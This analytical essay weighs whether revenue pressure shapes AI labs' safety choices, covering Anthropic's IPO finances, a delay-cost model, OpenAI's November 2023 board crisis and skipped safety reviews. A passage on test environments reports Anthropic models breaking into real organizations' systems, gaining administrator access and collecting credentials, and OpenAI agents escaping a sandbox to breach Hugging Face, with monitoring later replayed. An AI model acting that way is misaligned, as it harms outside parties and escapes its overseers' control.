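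Some of this money is more firmly committed than the rest. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, on top of the $110 billion for Amazon. Anthropic largely owes these sums however little computing power it uses. Rijo reports that the Google commitment rose to $121.3 billion a week later. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel their contracts with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027, so the large monthly bill from SpaceXAI is less binding than it looks. The National Law Review also notes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without a fixed amount, which the total leaves out.

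Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Usage fees made up 79% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026, Observer reports. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the same period. Based on figures in The Indian Express, the top five's share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third. But each of them was spending more than ever, and a safety decision that annoyed one of them could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter.

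Anthropic also estimates in the filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them, so anyone inside the company who argues for quicker enforcement is asking it to give up revenue, at least in the short run. Some of these customers probably pose little danger to outsiders, since Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that they include rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers.

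### Two series that both grow

Risk and money rise together in OpenAI's rows of the table, but this is weak support for the critics, since any two growing series will correlate. Anthropic's revenue in the four quarters up to September 2026 was about $2.0 billion, $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. The height of a child who grew by the same amount in each of those quarters would have a correlation of 0.99 with that revenue, where 1 is a perfect match, even though neither causes the other.

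Another problem with risk tiers is that a list of the first models to reach each tier can only go up, because it leaves out later models with lower ratings. The list would look the same even if OpenAI's later models had been much less dangerous.

Anthropic's record fits the critics' first claim less well. Its precautions against biological weapons date from May 2025, and in November 2026 its strongest model had still not reached CB-2. Over roughly the same time, its valuation rose from $180 billion to $1.5 trillion. Each tier covers a wide range of ability, so Mythos 5.2 may be far more dangerous than Opus 4 while remaining in the same tier. But the eightfold rise at least shows that investors were willing to value the company much more highly without its models reaching a new biological tier.

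Growth rates do not help the critics much either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, but Astra reached its first customers only in September, so most of that growth must have come from models with lower ratings.

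### Comparing models at the same time

Comparing models or decisions from the same few months removes most of the trend. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had a model rated Critical and revenue of about $10 billion, while Anthropic had no model at CB-2 and revenue of $17 billion. The more alarming rating went with the lower revenue, but this shows little because the ratings measure different dangers on different scales and the two companies count revenue differently.

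Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 allow a better comparison because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can buy Fable, which blocks most biology research and high-risk security work, but only vetted organizations get direct access to Mythos. The more dangerous version therefore has a much smaller market and no higher price, as one would expect if safeguards let a company sell most of a model's abilities without the dangerous ones.

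The most dangerous model may not be the most important one commercially, either. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's sales to recover in the last quarter of 2026 because of Claude Opus 5.5, which he considered the best product on the market at the time. Opus 5.5 is somewhat worse than Mythos 5.2 at finding security flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known vulnerabilities, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. But the gap is narrow, and a model that finds four-fifths of the flaws can still do harm. Among the strongest models, both danger and commercial value are high, and their exact ranking on each may not matter much.

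Danger and profit are hardest to separate when AI speeds up AI research. Rijo reports that Anthropic, in a new passage in its amended filing, wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic also told investors that its business depends on such acceleration. Filtering customers' requests does not reduce this danger, because the company itself is the user. In September, Anthropic still described its models as well below its human researchers, and Mowshowitz disputes how it applied the acceleration threshold to Mythos 5.2.

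That dispute points to a flaw in the whole comparison. Developers rate their own models and can change the scale. In August, two weeks before OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. If a company hesitated to put its most valuable models in a costly tier, the published ratings would understate the correlation that the critics suspect. Precautionary ratings could instead overstate it by making popular models look more dangerous than they are.

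### Sorting decisions by both stakes

Boards and committees decide about more than new models. The grid below sorts some real decisions by their commercial and safety stakes. Commercial stakes are "higher" if a decision could noticeably change a quarter's revenue or what investors will pay, and safety stakes are "higher" if a mistake could seriously harm people outside the company. The placements are judgments, and others might place some entries differently.

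| | Lower safety stakes | Higher safety stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher commercial stakes | Advertising in ChatGPT; the price of Fable 5.2 | Releasing GPT-6 Astra; relaxing Fable's filters |
| Lower commercial stakes | Postponing OpenAI's Pulse assistant | Securing test environments |

Advertising could become a large business for OpenAI, and a misleading advertisement is not a catastrophe. In December 2025 Altman put advertising, Pulse and several other projects on hold so that staff could improve ChatGPT after Google released a strong rival model. By February OpenAI was testing advertisements. The delay had nothing to do with safety, but it shows that a developer will postpone a new source of revenue when it sees a good enough reason. Pricing also combines high commercial stakes with low safety stakes. The Straits Times credits price cuts with part of OpenAI's recovery, and a lower price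 adds little danger as long as the safeguards stay in place.

Relaxing a filter directly affects both commercial and safety stakes. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers it, so every mistaken block gives a paying customer a worse product. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean that it removed only false alarms and the public lost nothing. If it is wrong, more dangerous requests now get through. Critics have this type of decision in mind, and a developer can make it without a launch or a board meeting.

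Securing a test environment is mainly a safety matter. The Indian Express describes exercises in which an outside company's test environment mistakenly allowed internet access, despite instructions prohibiting it. Four Anthropic models got into real organizations' systems without permission. One of them gained administrator access, collected login details, changed settings and read a person's private information. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No customer needed either test to allow internet access, and correct network settings would have cost very little.

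OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with a new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Security that would once have cost almost nothing now has a commercial cost. Constantin puts the computing overhead of such monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases.

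These incidents fit the first claim poorly because they did real harm to outsiders, even though the decisions behind them had little direct commercial value. A critic could reply that the rush to finish the next flagship model made people careless about the tests. Anthropic blames a misconfigured environment, which neither confirms nor rules out that rushing played a part. A simpler explanation is that nobody with the power to object was looking at network settings, and a safety committee that only reviews launches would not have seen them.

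The examples in the grid suggest that commercial and safety stakes are closely tied in flagship releases and in the strictness of safeguards, and more loosely or not at all elsewhere. Counting the examples would not show how often the two rise together, because they were chosen to fill the grid. A proper test would need a list of every significant decision at a developer over, say, a year, with somebody rating both stakes before anyone knew the outcome. No developer has published such a list.

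### What a month's delay would cost

The following example illustrates the commercial stakes of a flagship release, using Anthropic's real revenue but an invented model and delay. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $127 million a day. If a new model would add 10% to revenue and the safety team held it back for 28 days, the company would lose $12.7 million a day, or about $356 million in total. That is 3% of the quarter's revenue, a small loss for a company with $131.7 billion in the bank.

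If investors reacted badly to the delay and Anthropic's valuation fell by 1%, the drop would be $9.65 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, about 27 times the lost revenue. Based on the third quarter's revenue, the lost revenue would be about $516 million. A 1% fall from the $1.5 trillion valuation at the share sale would be $15 billion, 29 times as much.

The estimate of lost revenue may even be too high. Anthropic rented expensive capacity at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests that it had more demand than it could serve. If it can sell all its computing power, chips that are not running the new model can serve customers of the old ones, and the company loses only the extra that customers would have paid for the new model.

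A delay by itself would not justify a 1% fall in the valuation. Suppose investors discount future profits by 10% a year. Postponing all the company's profits by 28 days would then reduce its value by about 0.7%. If the new model accounts for a tenth of those profits, delaying only that model would reduce the value by about 0.07%, or $700 million at the May valuation. A 1% fall is almost 14 times as large, so it would make sense only if investors also concluded something worse, such as that the company was losing its lead.

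They have some reason to worry about that. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Customers who pay by usage can switch while a model is on hold. If 5% of revenue moved to a rival for a year, Anthropic would lose about $2.3 billion at the second quarter's rate, more than six times the direct cost of the delay. A hold should therefore cost little when rivals are behind or also holding back, and much more when one of them is about to release something better.

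A lower valuation also affects shareholders, trustees and the company differently. Shareholders lose $9.65 billion on paper and trustees without equity lose nothing, while the company gets less cash only if it is selling shares. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so a price 1% lower would have reduced the proceeds by about $0.8 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders together owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A 1% fall would cost them $1.5 billion in total, although they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares.

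Share prices also move for reasons that no safety committee controls. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company lost 13% of its market value, or around $260 billion, within hours. A board that tried to prevent every 1% movement would have little time for its other work. The pressure to protect the share price is probably strongest just before a company sells shares, when a lower price would reduce the money it raises and public attention is high.

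Both companies had real delays to explain to investors in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) gives the delay as six weeks, 50% longer than the one in the example. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and investors paid $83. The delay clearly did not deter them, though they might have paid more without it.

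OpenAI raised money soon after it withheld a flagship and paused training, steps it said in *People must remain in control of the future* came "at a real competitive cost". Nairametrics reports that investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, $150 billion less than the $1.4 trillion it had first sought. But Nairametrics links the smaller fundraising target to doubts about spending on AI infrastructure, and investors had also just learned that the run rate was $50 billion instead of $70 billion. They still valued the company about 47% higher than in March.

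## Microsoft, the investors and the OpenAI board in November 2023

Accounts and valuations show how much money depends on a decision, but not whether the money changes what a board decides. Critics who say it does usually cite one case. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back. Several of the people involved have since described those five days under oath in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft over the company's turn towards profit.

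### Who depended on whom

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo (the chief executive of the website Quora) came from outside it. Investors had no board seat and no vote on who ran OpenAI.

Microsoft was by far the largest investor in OpenAI. It committed $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express. Kahn (2023) reported in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of this by the time of the crisis. OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centers. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million, and Kahn thought it unclear whether the company could keep going without Microsoft's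 money.

Microsoft also had a lot to lose. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board in which the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, about seven times as much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figure in court but added that the return could just as easily have been zero. He also spoke of "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", because Microsoft had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

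Microsoft had earned nearly $9.5 billion in revenue connected with OpenAI by March 2025, according to recorded testimony from Microsoft executive Michael Wetter, reported in Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. That figure is revenue, not profit, and it includes the 16 months after the crisis, so the $92 billion projection is a better guide to what Microsoft thought was at stake in November 2023.

Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. These shares were rights to future profits that worked much like stock. OpenAI expected about $1 billion of revenue that year, so the valuation was roughly 86 times its sales. Most of that value depended on models that OpenAI had not yet built, and therefore on the people who would build them.

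### Why four directors voted against Altman

Sutskever explained his reasons in October 2025 in a deposition, a sworn interview before the trial. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The outside directors then asked him for a memo, and he wrote 52 pages that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear" if he heard about them.

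Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting to her a company lawyer's view about a review by the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body for reviewing models before release. Murati later made a similar accusation under oath, according to Futurism. Sutskever had not checked with the lawyer or the other people named in the memo. He testified that it had not occurred to him to do so, and that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is, though he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

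Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) quotes her as describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she also cited complaints from two senior managers and what she called his manipulation of board processes.

In her 2024 interview, which Transformer transcribed, Toner had given examples. She said that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board in advance, and that Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the company's startup fund. She also said that after she co-wrote a research paper that seemed to favor Anthropic over OpenAI, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Her interview and her deposition differ a little on how she heard about ChatGPT, though in both accounts management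 had not told the board. In the interview she said that the board learned of it on Twitter, and in the deposition she recalled an employee asking another director whether the board knew.

The four directors were not a long-standing faction. Sutskever testified that he thought Toner's publication was close to "obviously inappropriate", and that he had once supported removing her from the board or asking her to leave. He had rarely spoken to her or McCauley outside meetings before they discussed Altman's management.

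### From Friday to Tuesday

The board announced Altman's dismissal around noon on Friday, only minutes after telling him, and said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board, and Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Nadella had no warning, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He testified that a director should have contacted Microsoft beforehand, as OpenAI's largest investor and partner.

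Over the weekend, Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global Management and other investors worked to bring Altman back and replace the board. *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) relayed reports based on unnamed sources that these investors were already considering new directors, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Altman told investors that he wanted a new board and a different governance structure if he returned.

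OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

The directors also considered handing OpenAI's leadership to a competitor. On Saturday or Sunday they held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic about merging the two companies. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

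On Sunday Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, but the board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Late that night Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and offered jobs to OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote publicly that day, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions" (Fortune, 2023). Under oath in 2026, he explained that he had cared about OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed", according to The Indian Express.

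On Tuesday, 21 November, Altman discussed his return by text message with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the messages, which became a court exhibit. By evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Altman would be chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers "too risky a proposition". Altman also disliked the arrangement, but wrote that he wanted "to save this" and asked whether Microsoft would accept it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

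The board agreed to those terms the same day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The employees' share sale, which the crisis had put in doubt, went ahead.

On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, who could attend meetings and see the board's papers. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking into its ties with OpenAI. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors. One of them was Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in the text messages.

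### Nadella's part in the return

Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that his priority after the dismissal had been continuity for Microsoft's customers. Musk's lawyers asked about a 2023 interview in which Nadella described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them", which they took as a sign that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that he had been trying to tell customers they could rely on Microsoft, according to Exame (2026). Courthouse News reports his further explanation that Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

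He also complained that the board never gave him a proper explanation. "It was sort of amateur city, as far as I'm concerned," he told the jury. He had asked directors for the incidents behind the phrase "consistently candid", but could conclude only that there must have been some jealousy or miscommunication.

Reports disagree about whether Satya Nadella pressed for Altman's return. The Indian Express reports that he denied ever demanding it, and contrasts this with McCauley's recorded testimony that "Satya wanted to restore things to as they had been". Republic World also reports that he rejected the suggestion of pressure. But Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft*, which relies on The New York Times, reports that he acknowledged helping Altman return. The American Bazaar reports him saying that he had to be the adult in the room and get OpenAI working again by helping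 Altman back into the leadership. Neither of these last two accounts quotes him directly on this, and the Tribune gives "amateur hour" where other reporters heard "amateur city".

Both versions can be true, because Nadella could have helped Altman return without demanding that the board take him back. The text messages show that Nadella did at least help. He and his colleagues spent part of 21 November assessing possible directors, and he objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon. He defended this in court by saying that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

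In the messages, no one threatens to withhold money or computing power. The messages were also sent on the last day, when Altman's return was already under negotiation, so they cannot confirm or refute McCauley's memory of what Nadella wanted over the weekend. Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts, so Microsoft did not get everything it preferred.

Even so, Microsoft expected to make $92 billion from OpenAI and was helping to choose the people who would oversee it. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the candidates Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing, which is not the same as choosing directors for their compliance. He screened candidates for ties to Microsoft's competitors, but nobody in the exchange seems to have screened them for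 the ability to judge whether a model was dangerous.

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Microsoft had helped them do so, or whose memory of November 2023 was correct.

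Most of the witnesses also had an interest in the answer. Microsoft was a defendant, Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision. The text messages are more reliable on what they cover, because their writers were trying to close a deal rather than persuade a jury.

### What made the board give way

Microsoft's threat to hire OpenAI's staff was easier to believe than a threat to cut off its money and chips, though the latter looks more powerful. Kahn pointed out that Nadella could have suspended the next payment and cut off OpenAI's computing power, and that this would have done damage long before any court could help. But doing so would have hurt Microsoft's own customers, whom Nadella was trying to reassure, whereas hiring the staff would at least have given Microsoft the team. Nadella testified,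 "We wanted to hang on to the band," meaning that he did not want Altman and Brockman to start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI.

The directors may have feared that Microsoft would cut off OpenAI's access to chips, even if nobody mentioned it. But nobody has produced a message or testimony in which Microsoft threatened this, so there is much better evidence that Microsoft had influence through the job offer than through the chips.

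The other investors had little direct power over OpenAI. Much of their money had gone to employees and earlier investors whose shares they bought, and the company did not depend on their next payment. Kahn reported that some were threatening to pull out of the $86 billion share sale, which would have cost employees a lot of money. The investors' influence therefore worked mainly through the staff, so their money and the employees' shares should not be counted as two independent causes.

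Staff also had other reasons to sign the letter. Toner acknowledged that some were about to make a lot of money, but she also mentioned people who loved their team, wanted to keep their jobs or believed in the work. She said others feared that Altman would retaliate if he won. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she thought the company would otherwise collapse and its staff would end up at Microsoft. She expected Microsoft to care less about safety. Sarkari Forms reported her testimony.

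The signatures cannot show how much each motive mattered. If money had been the main one, employees with few shares should have signed less often than those with many. But about 97% of the staff signed, and the roughly 25 people who did not are too few for a useful comparison, even if their holdings were public.

The board also damaged its own position. In March 2024, OpenAI published the main findings of the outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, warning to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond, and that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

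Toner said the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. That is a good reason for silence before Friday noon but a poor one afterwards, when the board had to persuade OpenAI's employees and its biggest partner. The directors may have wanted to protect the managers who had confided in them. Their evidence also depended heavily on Murati, who was reportedly trying to rehire Altman by Sunday. Publishing the memo could have backfired if its main source no longer stood behind it.

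The board held out against the investors and OpenAI's executives for two days, and on Sunday it appointed Shear instead of reinstating Altman. It gave way only after nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The letter was probably the immediate cause of the board's reversal, and the job offer made the threat believable. The share sale gave many employees a financial reason to sign, and the board's silence did little to dissuade them.

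The directors seem to have been willing to accept a very large commercial loss. They discussed giving a rival control of OpenAI, and Toner was prepared to defend the company's destruction, either of which would have been ruinous for investors. But they could not run an AI company without staff.

### If Microsoft had not made the offer

An employee who resigns alone gives up a job and changes nothing, so a mass resignation depends on what employees expect their colleagues to do. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $2 million in the coming sale (an invented figure). If her colleagues stay, leaving could cost her most of that money. If they all leave, the sale collapses, her shares are worth very little and she has no reason to stay. Staying and leaving each make sense if everyone expects the others to do the same. Microsoft's offer made it much easier to leave together, because it gave everyone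 the same place to go on the same day.

No other employer could have offered the team Microsoft's combination of chips, cash and rights to OpenAI's technology, which would have let them carry on with similar work. Altman and Brockman were thinking about starting a company, but it would have had to raise money and find computing power during a worldwide chip shortage. Google or Meta would have hired many of the researchers, though probably not all 770 employees.

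The offer, which Nadella presented as a way to keep the team together, also gave a reason to support Altman's reinstatement even to safety-minded staff who distrusted Microsoft. Someone like Campbell might otherwise have preferred an OpenAI under Shear to one under Altman, but now she had to compare Altman's return with most of her colleagues working inside Microsoft.

Altman would still have had strong support without it. By Saturday he was already negotiating his return, the investors were looking for new directors, and the executives were warning of collapse. Nadella had also told Altman that he would back whatever Altman did next, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The board would probably still have faced a serious staff revolt, but with weeks rather than a single day to explain itself. It might then have kept more of its members or survived with a smaller company. It might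 also still have lost, especially if it had spent those weeks repeating that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

It is just as hard to judge whether a better explanation would have saved the board. Nadella's testimony implies that details might have changed his view, but a defendant accused of interfering has good reason to blame the directors' poor communication. A fuller account might also have drawn attention to how much of the case against Altman rested on claims Sutskever hadn't verified.

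### Whether it was a safety decision

According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

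WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so its conclusion deserves weight. But OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). A special committee of Taylor and Summers, who had become directors under the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the investigation. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

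Some of the published findings favored the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith.

Toner's account is harder to dismiss than a quick reading of the summary suggests. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's "small number of formal safety processes", and that the directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. Taylor replied to her interview by citing WilmerHale's finding, but did not address her specific claims.

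The finding does not contradict them, because it covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, whereas her complaint was about statements to the board. Directors can lose confidence in a chief executive who misinforms them about safety reviews, even if they don't believe that any particular product is unsafe. When the investigation ended, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). That complaint is also about oversight, and it relates to safety because overseeing safety was part of the board's job.

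Mollman cites a Bloomberg report of a more direct safety dispute, in which Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how fast OpenAI should commercialize potentially dangerous abilities. That disagreement may have made Sutskever less willing to give Altman the benefit of the doubt, but the reasons Sutskever gave under oath were about lying and management.

The case supports the critics less directly than they sometimes suggest. The directors did not try to stop a release, and nobody has shown that they judged a model too dangerous. Altman's dismissal is close to useless as evidence on whether commercial and safety stakes rise together, because its commercial stakes were very large but its safety stakes depend on whether his continued leadership made later accidents more likely.

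The episode is much better evidence about a board's power. OpenAI had given its directors legal control and kept investors off the board, and the directors used the strongest power they had. Within five days they reversed themselves and three of them lost their seats. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, concluded that it "looks like the money won". That is partly right, because much of the pressure was commercial. But the people under that pressure also had other reasons to want OpenAI to survive, and the board had prepared badly.

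Holding back a model would be less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees would keep their leader, and investors could still expect the revenue, only later. A board might therefore win a dispute over a three-month delay even though OpenAI's board lost this one. But if management refuses the delay, a board's last resort is to replace the chief executive, and after November 2023 everyone at OpenAI knew that the board had tried this and failed.

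## Insiders' accounts of launches over safety objections

Few boards try to dismiss a chief executive, but developers release new models every few months, and each time they can follow or override their internal checks. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from court testimony, leaks and former staff. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI, because several of its insiders testified under oath in the lawsuit with Musk.

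### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up the review process of their joint Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, in 2021. Microsoft said in a 2023 statement that the companies had defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later deployed elsewhere. It added that several advanced models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

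*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes two complaints involving this board. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

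The dispute over the enhancements is about what the directors knew. It doesn't show that OpenAI released the two disputed enhancements over anyone's objection, and a wrong count of approvals could come from carelessness or deceit. OpenAI was losing money and needed GPT-4 to succeed, but it's unclear how much that success depended on the two enhancements. The WilmerHale investigation, which OpenAI cited in response to Toner's complaints, doesn't settle how many enhancements the safety board had approved.

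There is better evidence for the India test. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. The New Yorker had published a similar account in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker also said that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. These accounts may share some sources, but together they make it very likely that the test took place without the board's approval.

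If The New Yorker is right, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, ignored the joint board's review at a time when it wanted a better search engine to compete with Google. That comes close to what the critics describe. But Microsoft didn't have to pressure anyone at OpenAI, because it already had the model and could run the test itself. A joint board can only work if both partners wait for its decision. A team eager to try a new model might also have skipped the review without thinking much about revenue.

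Campbell said that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because OpenAI would need processes that people reliably followed "as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own company. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the test went ahead without approval.

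### What Murati said about the lawyers

In May 2026 the jury watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board's review. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

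Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour to testify about nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Molo had asked him to assume that the allegations were true, and the jury never ruled on them.

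Murati knew firsthand what Altman had told her, and she risked a perjury charge if she lied. Her testimony also matches Sutskever's memo, but this adds little because she was the memo's main source. She now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Altman may also have misunderstood a lawyer and repeated the mistake.

If Murati's account is correct, the check failed without anyone overruling it. An executive who believes the lawyers have approved an exemption has no reason to object. A rule requiring the lawyers to confirm exemptions in writing might have helped her, but more courage or independence wouldn't have. A better version of OpenAI's main model would have mattered to its sales, but in her reported testimony Murati discussed Altman's honesty and did not connect the exemption to revenue.

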